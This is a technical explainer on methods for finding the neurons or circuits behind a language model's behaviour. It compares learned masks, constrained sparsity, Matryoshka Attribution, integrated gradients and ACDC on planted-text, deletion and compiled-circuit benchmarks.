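A ranking avoids the penalty weight and the random seed, but it still depends on several decisions, including the choice of baseline (the activation that stands for "off"). Chang and colleagues use zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every input and the model relies on it. It can get a high score with a zero baseline, but if the baseline is its mean, the difference $h_i - h'_i$ is zero, so IG and input times gradient both give it a score of 0. Gates require the same choice, because a closed gate must replace the activation with some value.

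The number of path points is easier to choose. For the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, IG should give $x$ a score of 1 on the path from 0 to 2. If we take the gradient at the end of each interval, 20 points give 0.90 and 300 give 0.99. Exact IG scores add up to the total change in the output, so we can measure the error and add points until it is small enough. Gate training has no equally simple test of whether the selection is the best one.

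The cut-off matters more. IG does not determine how many neurons a behaviour needs, so someone has to choose 0.1%, 0.5% or some other share. But the selections are nested, so the top 0.5% contains the top 0.1%, and trying another cut-off requires no new scores. With gates, a new $\lambda$ requires a new training run and can produce a selection that shares no neurons with the old one, as in the example of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

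Researchers also have to decide whether to select the neurons with the highest scores in each layer or across the whole model. Chang and colleagues tried both on models in which they had trained a new text into 0.1% of the neurons, chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of those neurons that were among the 0.5% selected.

| Model and method | Top 0.5% of each layer | Top 0.5% of the whole model |
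|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, IG | 29.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT2-XL, hard-concrete | 68.0 | 63.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B, IG | 39.6 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B, hard-concrete | 82.3 | 55.8 |

For IG on GPT2-XL, this decision changed the result by a factor of five without changing any score. Chang and colleagues explain that all the methods give higher scores to neurons in the lowest layers, so a global ranking selects few from the upper ones. IG has this bias because the scores in a layer sum to the change in output when the whole layer goes from zero to its actual activations. The scores therefore have a larger total in a layer whose removal would wreck the model, even if the damage has nothing to do with the text in question.

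Selecting within each layer suits this experiment because the experimenters deliberately spread the new text evenly over the layers. If a real behaviour used 500 neurons in one layer of Pythia-6.9B and none elsewhere, taking 82 from each layer would miss at least 418 of them and select more than 2,500 irrelevant ones.

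## Can the tuning be avoided?

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is hard to set because nobody knows in advance how many gates a given value will leave open. Some methods instead fix the number of open gates and learn $\lambda$ during training. Others change how the gates get their gradients, or learn to rank units by importance so that we can choose later how many to keep. All of these methods still have some settings to choose.

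### Setting a limit on open gates

*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* keeps the hard-concrete gates but turns the penalty into a limit. For $n$ gates on a frozen model, let $D$ be the expected share of gates that are not closed, and let $r$ be the largest share we allow. The problem is then

$$\min_{\log\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i P(z_i \neq 0) \le r.$$

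The usual way to solve such a problem is through its Lagrangian,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] + \lambda\,(D - r), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

This looks like the old objective, except that $\lambda$ (now called a multiplier) changes during training. At each step the gate parameters move down the gradient, and simultaneously $\lambda$ moves up by an amount proportional to the excess:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda (D - r)\big).$$

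The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, so training at first only lowers the loss. If 92% of gates are open, the limit is 30% and $\eta_\lambda = 0.001$, the first step raises $\lambda$ by 0.00062. $\lambda$ keeps growing until the pressure to close gates outweighs the loss. The extra computation is negligible because $D$ has an exact formula.

This rule tends to overshoot. Suppose $\lambda$ has reached 0.5 when $D$ falls one percentage point below the limit. The next step lowers $\lambda$ by only 0.00001, so gates keep closing long after enough have closed. *Controlled Sparsity* therefore uses a dual restart, which resets $\lambda$ to 0 whenever the limit is met. The share of open gates may then rise slightly above the limit, causing $\lambda$ to grow again. In the paper's experiments, the share soon settled.

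The table shows the expected share of open gates that single runs reached on average under different limits. The networks are a small digit classifier, a Wide-ResNet and a ResNet18.

| Limit | Digit classifier | Wide-ResNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| 35% | 36.3% | 35.1% | 35.7% |
| 50% | 50.9% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| 65% | 65.4% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.5% |

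Most runs ended within one point of the limit, while finding the right fixed penalty had taken at least six runs. The resulting networks were about as accurate as before. On the Wide-ResNet, a limit of 50% gave a validation error of 4.02%, the same as a fixed penalty that happened to leave 48% of gates open. Setting a limit therefore lets us skip the search, at least when the weights train along with the gates, as they did in all these experiments.

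A limit can also reach selections that no fixed penalty can. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 1 with no neurons, 0.6 with one and 0 with two. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per neuron, the totals are $1$, $0.6 + \lambda$ and $2\lambda$. One neuron would give the lowest total only if $\lambda$ were both below 0.4 and above 0.6, so the selection jumps from two neurons to none at $\lambda = 0.5$. A limit of one neuron has a clear solution, but adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$ may not lead to it, because values below 0.5 favour two neurons and values above 0.5 favour none. *Controlled Sparsity* acknowledges that $\lambda$ could oscillate in such cases, though in its experiments the oscillations died out quickly.

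### What a limit leaves open

The limit applies to the sampled gates, but the final selection uses the noise-free median gates. If every gate has $\log\alpha = -0.75$, then $D$ is 70% and meets a limit of 70%, yet every median gate is about 0.19, so the selection removes no units. Something like this happened in a Wide-ResNet when the gates' learning rate was too low. Small limits are safer because a median gate is open only if the sampled gate is open more than half the time, so the final share of open gates is always less than twice $D$. With a limit of 0.5%, that share stays below 1%.

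*L0onie*, the image compression paper, closes this gap by updating the multiplier with the actual size of the final network. That size has no useful gradient because it is a count, so the gates are trained with the gradient of the expected size instead.

The multiplier's learning rate $\eta_\lambda$ is a new setting. *Controlled Sparsity* used a different value for almost every network, from 0.00003 to 0.001. Values in this range would be far too small for a language model's neurons if we train the gates with plain gradient descent. Because $D$ is an average, $\lambda$ must reach about 524 on Pythia-6.9B for the penalty to be 0.001 per open gate. If the gates start at $\log\alpha = 2.2$ and the limit is 0.5%, reaching that value takes more than half a million steps at a rate of 0.001 and about 540 steps at a rate of 1.

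The user must also still set the gates' learning rate, starting value and temperature, and choose between one limit for the whole model and one per layer. *Controlled Sparsity* handled 48 separate limits in a ResNet-50 without difficulty, where the penalty method would require tuning 48 penalty weights. But the ResNet-50's error was lower with a single overall limit of 30% (29.7%) than when each layer had to meet that limit separately (31.7%).

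The biggest remaining choice is the limit itself. A penalty weight lets the number of selected neurons depend on how much each one helps, but with a limit we choose that number ourselves. If a behaviour needs 20 neurons and the limit allows 82, $\lambda$ returns to 0 once the selection is within the limit, and no penalty remains to close the gates of neurons that have no effect. The selection can then include up to 62 useless neurons. We could lower the limit until the loss rises, but this would again require repeated runs.

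A limit doesn't help with redundancy either. In the earlier example, where neurons $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable and $c$ makes a small contribution, the best pair is $c$ with either $a$ or $b$. The other interchangeable neuron is left out until the limit allows all three.

Edge Pruning, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues, uses a target with hard-concrete gates on a frozen language model. Its gates sit on the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. As Arora and colleagues describe it, the sparsity term is

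$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2,$$

where $s$ is the expected share of closed gates, $t$ is the target, and training raises both multipliers by gradient ascent. If too many gates close, $\lambda_1$ can fall below zero and start to reward open gates, so this term pulls towards an exact number instead of setting a maximum. Arora and colleagues still had to tune the learning rate and the target when they adapted the method to whole heads and blocks. They even allowed targets outside the range from 0 to 1. No mask can close more than all its gates, so a target above 1 simply keeps up the pressure to close them.

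### An earlier budget method

Lemaire, Achkar and Jodoin (2018), in *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization*, combined hard-concrete gates with a size limit four years before *Controlled Sparsity*. They multiply the usual L0 penalty by a factor that grows as the network approaches its budget. Let $q$ be the size the network would have if we removed its closed units now. The factor is

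$$f(q) = \frac{(q - q_0)^2}{(q_1 - q)(q_1 - q_0)} \quad\text{for } q_0 < q < q_1.$$

It is 0 at or below $q_0$ and infinite at or above $q_1$. The lower value $q_0$ stays just under the final budget, while $q_1$ falls during training from the full size of the network to that budget.

For a network of size 100 with a final budget of 20, $q_1$ is 60 halfway through training. At that point the factor is about 0.08 for a network of size 30, 2.25 for size 50, and 38 for size 59. The network therefore has to shrink roughly in step with the schedule. If it started within its budget, as standard barrier methods require, most units would be off most of the time and would get little gradient from the loss.

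Because $q$ is a count, no gradient passes through $f$. The factor is an automatic schedule for the penalty weight, but a fixed $\lambda$ still multiplies the whole term, and *Controlled Sparsity* criticises the method for this. The shape of the schedule also matters. When $q_1$ fell at a constant rate, gradients spiked near the end of training. An exponential schedule worked well for severe pruning, by up to a factor of 16, but gave worse results for mild pruning. Lemaire and colleagues chose an S-shaped schedule, which is slow at both ends and fast in the middle.

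### Changing how gates get their gradients

Another approach keeps the selection problem as it is and gives the gates a better gradient. *L0onie* trains with median gates instead of sampled ones, because sampled gates gave worse results. This removes the random masks that can make two runs differ, but without noise, a closed gate has almost no way to reopen. In *L0onie*'s runs, the network's size barely changed once it met the limit, so the rest of training mostly adjusted the weights of a fixed subnetwork. With frozen weights, there would be little left to adjust, and the selection would depend heavily on the first part of training.

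Uniform gradient sampling, from Li and Janson's work on optimal ablation, draws gate values evenly between 0 and 1 to estimate the gradient. The reason this can work is easiest to see with one coin-flip gate. The exact gradient of the expected loss with respect to the probability of being open is $\ell(1) - \ell(0)$, and

$$\ell(1) - \ell(0) = \int_0^1 \ell'(z)\,dz.$$

The slope of the loss at a uniformly random $z$ therefore has the correct average. For the earlier loss $(1-z)^2$, the average is $-1$, the correct value, whereas the straight-through estimator gave $-0.2$ when the gate was open 90% of the time. Uniform draws are also never clipped, so no gradient is lost to clipping.

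With several gates, drawing all of them uniformly between 0 and 1 would give the wrong average slope. If $a$ and $b$ are redundant and the loss is $(1-a)(1-b)$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $-(1-b)$. If $b$ is open 90% of the time, the correct average is $-0.1$. Drawing $b$ uniformly gives $-0.5$, because its values then average 0.5 instead of 0.9. The values drawn for each gate must therefore average to its current probability of being open.

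The scores that Arora and colleagues list make it hard to compare uniform gradient sampling with hard-concrete sampling. On three benchmark tasks, uniform gradient sampling scores about 1.0, while their version of Edge Pruning, which uses hard-concrete sampling, scores between 2.2 and 3.4. But they tuned Edge Pruning themselves and took the other scores from published results. A selection that reproduced the model's normal behaviour exactly would also score about 1 on this metric, and exaggerating that behaviour raises the score. The gap may therefore reflect differences in training objective more than in gradient quality.

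### Learning an order

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al.) removes both the penalty and the fixed target. It learns one score $S_i$ for each of $N$ units, so we can then select the top $k$ for any $k$. The name refers to nested dolls, because the top 10 units always include the top 5. All scores start at 0, and each training step does the following:

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $N-1$.
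2. Find the number $c_k$ for which the mask entries $z_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k)$ add up to $k$.
3. Run the model with each unit set to a mixture, $z_i$ parts its normal activation and $1 - z_i$ parts its activation on a second input.
4. Compute the loss on the behaviour and update the scores by gradient descent.

Suppose three neurons have scores 2, 0 and $-1$, and the budget is $k = 1$. The mask entries add up to 1.12 if we shift all scores by $-1$, which is over the budget, and to 0.88 if we shift them by $-1.5$, which is under it. Repeatedly halving the interval between these shifts gives $c_1 = -1.24$. The same procedure gives $c_2 = 0.64$ for a budget of 2.

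| Score | Mask entry at $k=1$ | Mask entry at $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The mask needs no sparsity term because its total is fixed, so one neuron can open further only if others close. Raising the total opens every neuron further but never changes their order.

The mask at $k=1$ is still far from selecting one neuron. This is the familiar mismatch between gates that are partly open in training and gates that are fully open or closed afterwards. Training can reduce the mismatch by spreading out the scores. With scores of 20, 0 and $-10$, the entries at $k=1$ are 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00 to two decimal places.

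Random budgets also make the starting value less of a problem. In the earlier example of a behaviour that needs ten neurons at once, half-open gates got almost no signal from the loss, so the penalty closed all ten. In Matryoshka Attribution, some early steps have a budget near 95% of the units. At those steps, the loss falls at a rate of 0.63 as one gate opens, instead of 0.002, so the scores get a clear signal.

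However, a single order can miss the best selection at some sizes, because the best selections of different sizes may not be nested. With the earlier loss $(1-ab)(1-0.7c)$, the best single neuron is $c$, and the best pair is $a$ and $b$. With fully open or closed gates, putting $c$ first gives a loss of 0.3 at both $k=1$ and $k=2$. Putting $a$ and $b$ first gives losses of 1 and 0, which is worse on average, so the best overall order misses the best pair.

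In practice, units in a smaller selection may rarely be missing from a larger one. Arora and colleagues trained separate masks at different levels of sparsity with two older methods. On average, the larger selection included 97% of the units in the smaller one with the first method and 90% with the second, which used hard-concrete gates. These units were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, though, and the overlap may be lower for single neurons because each has many more units it could combine with.

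### The link to attribution rankings

Matryoshka Attribution trains a mask, but its first step produces an attribution ranking. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the loss falls as mask entry $z_i$ rises. This is the input-times-gradient score of unit $i$, computed on the masked model. Raising $S_i$ raises $z_i$, but $c_k$ must then fall to keep the total at $k$, which lowers all the other entries. Combining the two effects, plain gradient descent changes each score by

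$$\Delta S_i = \eta\, z_i(1-z_i)\,(g_i - \bar g),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average of all the $g_j$, each weighted by $z_j(1-z_j)$. A unit moves up if it helps more than this average.

At the first step all scores are 0, so every mask entry equals $t = k/N$. The factor $z_i(1-z_i)$ is then the same for every unit, and $\bar g$ is the unweighted mean. Each new score is therefore the unit's input-times-gradient score minus the mean score, multiplied by a constant. Arora and colleagues call these centred scores. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the order of the units.

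The budget is random, so we can also ask what the first step does on average. As $k$ ranges from 1 to $N-1$, $t$ runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which traces the path used by integrated gradients (IG). For large $N$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta S_i] \approx \eta\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,\big(g_i(t) - \bar g(t)\big)\,dt.$$

This is $\eta/6$ times a centred IG score in which each point $t$ on the path has weight $6t(1-t)$, which is 1.5 in the middle and 0 at both ends. This weighting changes the scores of units that matter mainly near one end. In the behaviour that needs ten neurons, $g_i(t) = t^9$, so ordinary IG gives each neuron 0.1 and the weighted version gives about 0.045. The distribution of budgets sets the weights, and one choice of distribution makes them all equal, which recovers ordinary IG.

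Even then, the scores would differ from Chang and colleagues' layer-by-layer scores, because all units move together along one path that starts from their activations on a second input instead of from zero.

After the first step, the method differs from IG. The factor $z_i(1-z_i)$ is largest when $z_i$ is near 0.5, so training concentrates on units close to the cut-off. The gradients are also computed with the other units' mask values already changed, so the scores reflect interactions between units. On [a circuit benchmark](#do-the-selected-units-preserve-the-behaviour-on-their-own), a variant without learning scored about the same as IG and well below the full method.

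The example with redundant neurons $a$ and $b$ shows how learning can change the order. With the loss $(1-a)(1-b) + 0.05(1-c)$, a first step at $k=1$ and $\eta = 1$ raises the scores of $a$ and $b$ by 0.046 each and lowers that of $c$ by 0.091, so the redundant pair comes first, as with IG. But the order with the lowest average loss is $a$, $c$, $b$ (or $b$, $c$, $a$), so with enough training the second redundant neuron should drop to last place, as it does under the keep loss. The ranking after the first step is therefore better for removing the behaviour.

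### What still needs tuning

Arora and colleagues found that only the learning rate needed tuning when selecting whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and that a wide range of values worked. Plain gradient descent performed about as well as Adam, though at a learning rate of 3 instead of 0.05.

Single neurons required one more change. Adam adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the gradient size it divides by, so its first step is

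$$\Delta S_i = -\eta\,\frac{G_i}{|G_i| + \epsilon},$$

where $G_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $S_i$. With the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of 0.01 and one of 0.00001 both move a score by almost exactly $\eta$. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so a neuron that is barely better than average rises as fast as one that is essential. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the first gradient moves its score by $0.5\eta$ and the second by $0.001\eta$. On tasks such as addition, Adam with the usual $\epsilon$ was worse than IG at finding small sets of neurons that preserve the behaviour, and training four times as long didn't close the gap. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01 did.

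The distribution of budgets is another choice. If the candidates are the smallest GPT-2's 36,864 neurons and all budgets are equally likely, only 1% of steps, or about 50 in a run of 5,000, train with a budget of 1% of the neurons or less. A log-uniform distribution, which makes small budgets more likely, raises the share to 56%. In line with this, Arora and colleagues found that log-uniform budgets gave better small selections than equally likely budgets did, but worse large ones.

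Training length still matters. On the benchmark, training for ten times as many steps improved the score on all 12 combinations of task and model, so the standard runs had not found the best order. Repeating the standard training with three random seeds gave similar average scores, but on one task for Llama the standard deviation was 0.43 around a mean of 2.50. These repeats do not measure how much the selected units changed between seeds.

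The researcher also has to decide where to cut the ranking, and the scores have no natural threshold. Adding 5 to every score lowers $c_k$ by 5 and leaves the mask unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. But trying another cut-off requires no new training. For Arora and colleagues, training hard-concrete or similar masks at a range of sparsity levels took about 50 times as much compute as one run of Matryoshka Attribution.

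## Do the methods find neurons whose location is known?

Nobody knows which neurons of an ordinary language model store a given text, so it is hard to check whether a method has selected the right ones. Chang and colleagues therefore train a new text into neurons they chose themselves and test whether each method finds those neurons. They call this the INJ (injection) benchmark.

### Planting a text

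The texts are 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they can't have memorised these sentences. For each definition, Chang and colleagues take a fresh copy of the model, draw a random 1% or 0.1% of the feed-forward output vectors $v_i$, and train only those vectors on the definition. They stop when the average loss per token falls below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical token probability above 0.95. The copy can then reproduce the definition from its first token.

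Each output vector belongs to one neuron, so the random draw also determines which neurons are planted. A method selects a fixed share of the neurons in every layer, and its recall is the percentage of planted neurons that it selected. If the selection is the same size as the planted set, recall is also the percentage of selected neurons that were planted.

The test covers hard-concrete gates, Slimming, leave-one-out, integrated gradients (IG) and activation size, on four models ranging in size from the smallest GPT-2 to Pythia-6.9B. The table shows recall in Pythia-6.9B when 1% of the neurons (about 5,240) were planted and each method selected 1%.

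| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| Slimming | 39.9% |
| Hard-concrete gates | 36.8% |
| IG | 12.8% |
| Activation size | 7.9% |
| Random choice | 1.0% |

Both learned masks found about three times as many planted neurons as IG. But about 60% of the neurons they selected had never been trained on the text.

Slimming did slightly better than the gates, although it uses no noise and its L1 penalty shrinks the entries it keeps. Shrinkage does little harm here because the test uses only the order of the scores. The advantage over IG therefore seems to come from learning a mask, not from the hard-concrete distribution.

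The gap nearly closes in the smallest GPT-2 when only 0.1% of the neurons, or 37, hold the text. Hard-concrete gates found 56.4% of them, Slimming 58.9% and IG 53.5%. In Pythia-6.9B with 0.1% planted, activation size, which ignores the loss, beat IG by 34.0% to 29.3%. This is possibly because training makes each vector longer when only a few must store a whole definition, and activation size depends on vector length.

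Larger selections include more of the planted neurons. When 0.1% of neurons were planted and 0.5% were selected, the gates' recall was above 80% in three of the four models. But a selection that size is five times as large as the planted set, so at least 80% of it must be other neurons.

### Ranking without a hint about layers

The planted neurons are spread evenly over the layers, so selecting the same share of every layer uses some information about where they are. The table gives recall in percent when Chang and colleagues instead rank all of a model's neurons together and select as many as they planted.

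| Model | Planted neurons | Hard-concrete | Slimming | Leave-one-out | IG | Activation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37 | 51.2 | 62.7 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-2 | 369 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 24.0 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 307 | 49.8 | 18.1 | 14.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 3,072 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 328 | 45.6 | 45.0 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 8.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 3,277 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
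| Pythia-6.9B | 524 | 28.7 | 39.1 | – | 19.7 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5,243 | 31.5 | 35.0 | – | 8.9 | 4.1 |

Both masks beat IG in every row. IG comes close in GPT-2 only with the hint. Without it, IG drops from 53.5% to 36.0%, while the gates lose about five points and Slimming gains four.

Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they learn to switch off many neurons together, whereas the other methods judge each neuron individually. The leave-one-out scores fit this explanation. With 37 planted neurons in GPT-2, each one carries a large part of the text, and removing them one at a time works better than the gates. With 369, each carries less, and leave-one-out falls to 24.0% while the gates still reach 46.6%. (The last two rows have no leave-one-out scores. On Pythia-6.9B, the method takes about 8.5 hours per memorised sequence.)

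Neither mask is consistently better. The gates found far more planted neurons in GPT2-XL, and Slimming found more in Pythia-6.9B. This pattern could come from real differences between the methods or from uneven tuning.

### Could the gap be luck?

Four models, two planted shares and three selection sizes give 24 comparisons between each mask and IG. Chang and colleagues ran a paired t-test for each one on the layer-by-layer selections, requiring a p-value below $0.05/24$, or about 0.002, to allow for the number of tests. Slimming beat IG in all 24 tests, and the gates beat IG in 23. The exception was GPT-2 with 0.1% planted and 0.1% selected, where the gates' p-value was 0.006.

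Two repeats in that setting gave similar results. With a new random choice of planted neurons, recall was 57.9% for the gates, 59.6% for Slimming and 54.0% for IG. With 328 definitions, including some from 2022 and 2023, recall was 58.3%, 59.2% and 53.3%.

The differences are therefore unlikely to come from a lucky set of definitions. But the tests treat the tuned hyperparameters as fixed, and both repeats used the setting in which the methods are closest. The much larger gaps in the bigger models were measured only in the original runs, although each of those runs averages over about 150 separate random draws.

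### Planted neurons that store nothing

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the vectors they train may not help to store the text. We can see why from the gradient that trains an output vector:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t h_{i,t}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_t},$$

where $o_t$ is the layer's output at token $t$. If neuron $i$ has an activation near zero throughout the definition, its vector gets almost no gradient. Even a large change to the vector would hardly matter, because the neuron writes $h_{i,t} v_i$. Such a neuron is on the list of planted neurons, but a perfect method would leave it out. The highest achievable recall is therefore below 100% by an unknown amount.

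To reduce this problem, Chang and colleagues lowered the planted share from 1% to 0.1%, which makes it harder for the model to learn the text without using all the chosen vectors. Recall generally rose, even though random guessing does ten times worse at the lower share. One could also measure how much each planted neuron's contribution changed during training and drop those that barely changed from the list.

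The opposite error is also possible. A definition contains ordinary phrases such as "also known as", which the copy presumably still uses its original neurons to produce. A keep loss should open those neurons' gates because the recitation depends on them, but they count as mistakes in this test. Recall measures how well a method finds what training changed, which is a smaller set than all the neurons behind the recitation.

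### Planted text and natural memories

A model may also store a text it memorises during its original training differently from one planted by the benchmark. Original training changes every weight, including the matrix $W$, which determines when a neuron is active. The benchmark keeps $W$ frozen, so the planted neurons keep responses that were learned for other purposes. Ordinary training might also concentrate a text in a few layers, or in neurons that already respond to similar text, whereas the benchmark scatters it at random.

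Selecting the same share of neurons from every layer, as Ghosal and colleagues also did on their own model, would be a problem if a memory were concentrated in a few layers. The methods rank in a similar order when tested by [removing neurons that store naturally memorised text](#does-switching-off-the-selected-neurons-remove-the-behaviour-and-nothing-else), which is the best evidence that the results extend beyond planted text.

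### Networks compiled from a program

Another way to know the answer in advance is to build a network that contains a known circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out a task. Circuits that researchers have mapped by hand in real models are a less reliable standard. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the right name, and found that some components outside the published circuit affected the output more than some inside it.

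A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the circuit is known exactly. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses two networks made this way. One computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", and the other reverses a list. The units are much larger than neurons. A whole feed-forward block counts as one unit, and an attention head counts as three.

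"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares three methods. Subnetwork probing learns a mask with a sparsity penalty, following Louizos and colleagues, and rounds the mask's values to 0 or 1 at the end. A gradient ranking scores each unit by the absolute value of input times gradient. ACDC, which the paper introduces, works backwards from the output and replaces the value of one connection at a time with its value from another input. If the output barely changes, ACDC permanently removes that connection.

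The score is the area under a curve (AUC) that plots the share of the true circuit a method finds against the share of other units it wrongly includes. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Network and target | Learned mask | Gradient ranking | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x", units | 0.818 | 0.909 | 0.750 |
| Fraction of "x", connections | 0.525 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
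| Reversal, units | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.312 |
| Reversal, connections | 0.193 | 0.577 | 0.200 |

The gradient ranking comes first or ties for first every time. (Conmy and colleagues write in the main text that ACDC did best on reversal, but these scores from their appendix contradict that.) The scoring partly explains the gradient ranking's lead. A ranking gives a point on the curve for every possible cut-off, but a learned mask gives only one per penalty weight and ACDC one per threshold. Conmy and colleagues join the points by the least favourable steps, so a method with few distinct points loses area under the curve, and a score of 0.2 doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than guessing.

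The replacement value mattered even more. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from another input, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. This is likely because most weights and activations in a compiled network are already zero, so zeroing an unused component changes nothing. Few trained networks are that sparse, and two compiled networks are too few to rank the methods.

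Conmy and colleagues also tested the methods on a model with no circuit to find. They took a small model that had learned to continue repeated text, reset its weights, and ran the methods again. All the methods matched the target output better on the trained model than on the reset one. But with zero ablation, the learned mask and the gradient ranking also made progress towards matching the output on the reset model. The mask did so to some extent even when values from another input were used instead of zeros. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that do not exist. A mask is trained, so it can fit a behaviour that the network never learned. Running the gates on a reset copy of a language model would also be a useful control when selecting neurons.

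### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits and more natural weights. They start from a compiled program, assign each of its steps to a head or feed-forward block in a new transformer, and train the transformer with three losses:

- **Matching.** They replace one step's activation with its value on a second input, in the program and in the transformer. The two outputs should agree.
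- **Strictness.** They make the same kind of replacement in a component with no assigned step. The output should not change.
- **Behaviour.** Without any replacement, the transformer should give the right answer.

Training continues until the transformer passes the first two checks on every validation example. The comparison uses 16 of these models, which perform small tasks such as removing repeated tokens or spotting spam by keywords. The methods compared include ACDC, masks on components, masks on connections, a plain gradient ranking of connections, and a version of that ranking that uses integrated gradients. All scores are AUCs for connections.

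The next table shows how often one method beats another if we draw one score at random from each, with ties counting half.

| First method | Second method | First scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Mask on components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| ACDC | Mask on connections | 54% | 0.028 |
| ACDC | IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Mask on components | IG | 32% | 0.001 |
| Mask on connections | IG | 49% | 0.31 |
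| Mask on components | Plain gradients | 84% | 0.0002 |
| Mask on connections | Plain gradients | 89% | 0.00003 |

Gupta and colleagues call ACDC significantly better than both kinds of mask, but the evidence is weak for masks on connections. ACDC's lead over them is small, at 54% to 46%, and the p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for the ten pairs of methods compared.

Masks on components did clearly worse than IG, but the scoring puts them at a disadvantage because it treats a connection as selected whenever the mask keeps both of its ends. If the true circuit runs from A to B to C, with no direct link from A to C, a mask that correctly keeps all three components is still marked wrong for including the connection from A to C.

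### Do the two kinds of test agree?

Masks find far more planted neurons than IG, but in the trained circuits a mask on connections only matches IG and a mask on components does worse. Gupta and colleagues offer a possible reason. They noticed very small gradients in their models, perhaps because training had continued until every check was perfect. Small gradients would hurt masks and plain gradients more than IG, which also uses gradients from the rest of its path. This may not fully explain the gap, since planted text also has a loss close to zero and masks did well there.

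The size of the search could also matter. One of Gupta and colleagues' networks has about 30 components (6 layers, each with 4 heads and a feed-forward block), while Pythia-6.9B has more than half a million neurons. Adjusting all the gates together may help more when thousands of neurons each contribute a little to the same text. The two tests also apply IG differently, with Chang and colleagues scoring the neurons of one layer at a time and Gupta and colleagues scoring connections between components.

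Some of the trained circuits that serve as the answer key do not fully pass a keep test. When Gupta and colleagues set every component outside the circuit to its mean, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On one of the two numerical tasks, no answer stayed within the tolerance of 0.05, though most stayed within 0.25. One reason may be that the strictness loss replaces only one outside component at a time, so outside components can back each other up. Gupta and colleagues later trained more models, replacing about half of the outside components at once to discourage such backups, but the comparison of methods used the earlier 16 models.

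The planted texts are the more relevant evidence for choosing a method to select single neurons, because they test that task directly in real language models. In those tests, learned masks did better than IG with a zero baseline. The results from trained circuits suggest that this advantage may not extend to larger units or to other ways of computing IG. Repeating the planted-text tests with a different IG baseline would show how much of the gap is due to the zero baseline.

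## Does switching off the selected neurons remove the behaviour and nothing else?

When researchers plant a text in a model, they know which neurons they trained on it. Nobody has that information for texts a model memorised during its original training, so Chang and colleagues test the selected neurons by removing them. In their deletion benchmark, DEL, they select neurons for one memorised sequence, set them to zero, and check what the model has forgotten. A good selection erases the target sequence and leaves the model's other memories intact.

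For the two Pythia models, whose training data is public, they searched a sample of 102,400 training sequences. They kept a sequence if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 48 with at most 20 characters wrong. After dropping repetitive sequences and near-duplicates, they had 505 for each model, including author biographies, publishers' addresses and appeals for donations. GPT2-XL's training data is not public, and an automatic search of other collections found fewer than ten sequences, so they gathered 105 by hand, including poems, Bible verses, software licences and mailing addresses. They used five sequences from each set for tuning and the rest for testing.

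The main score is accuracy, the percentage of suffix tokens the model predicts correctly when it is given all the true tokens before them. It starts at about 99% or higher. After each removal, Chang and colleagues record how far accuracy falls on the target and, on average, on the other memorised sequences. They also record the rise in perplexity on 2,048 random passages. They leave the lowest layer alone, because removing neurons there damages the recall of every sequence. Selecting 0.5% of each remaining layer in Pythia-6.9B then means removing about 2,500 neurons, with these results:

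| Method | Accuracy lost on target | Accuracy lost on other memorised text | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-concrete gates | 57.7 points | 14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| IG | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activation size | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Switching off random neurons makes almost no difference, so every method finds neurons that matter for the target. Switching off the neurons chosen by the gates erases the most of the target memory, but it also does the most damage to other memories and raises perplexity on random text by about 10% from a baseline of 5.24.

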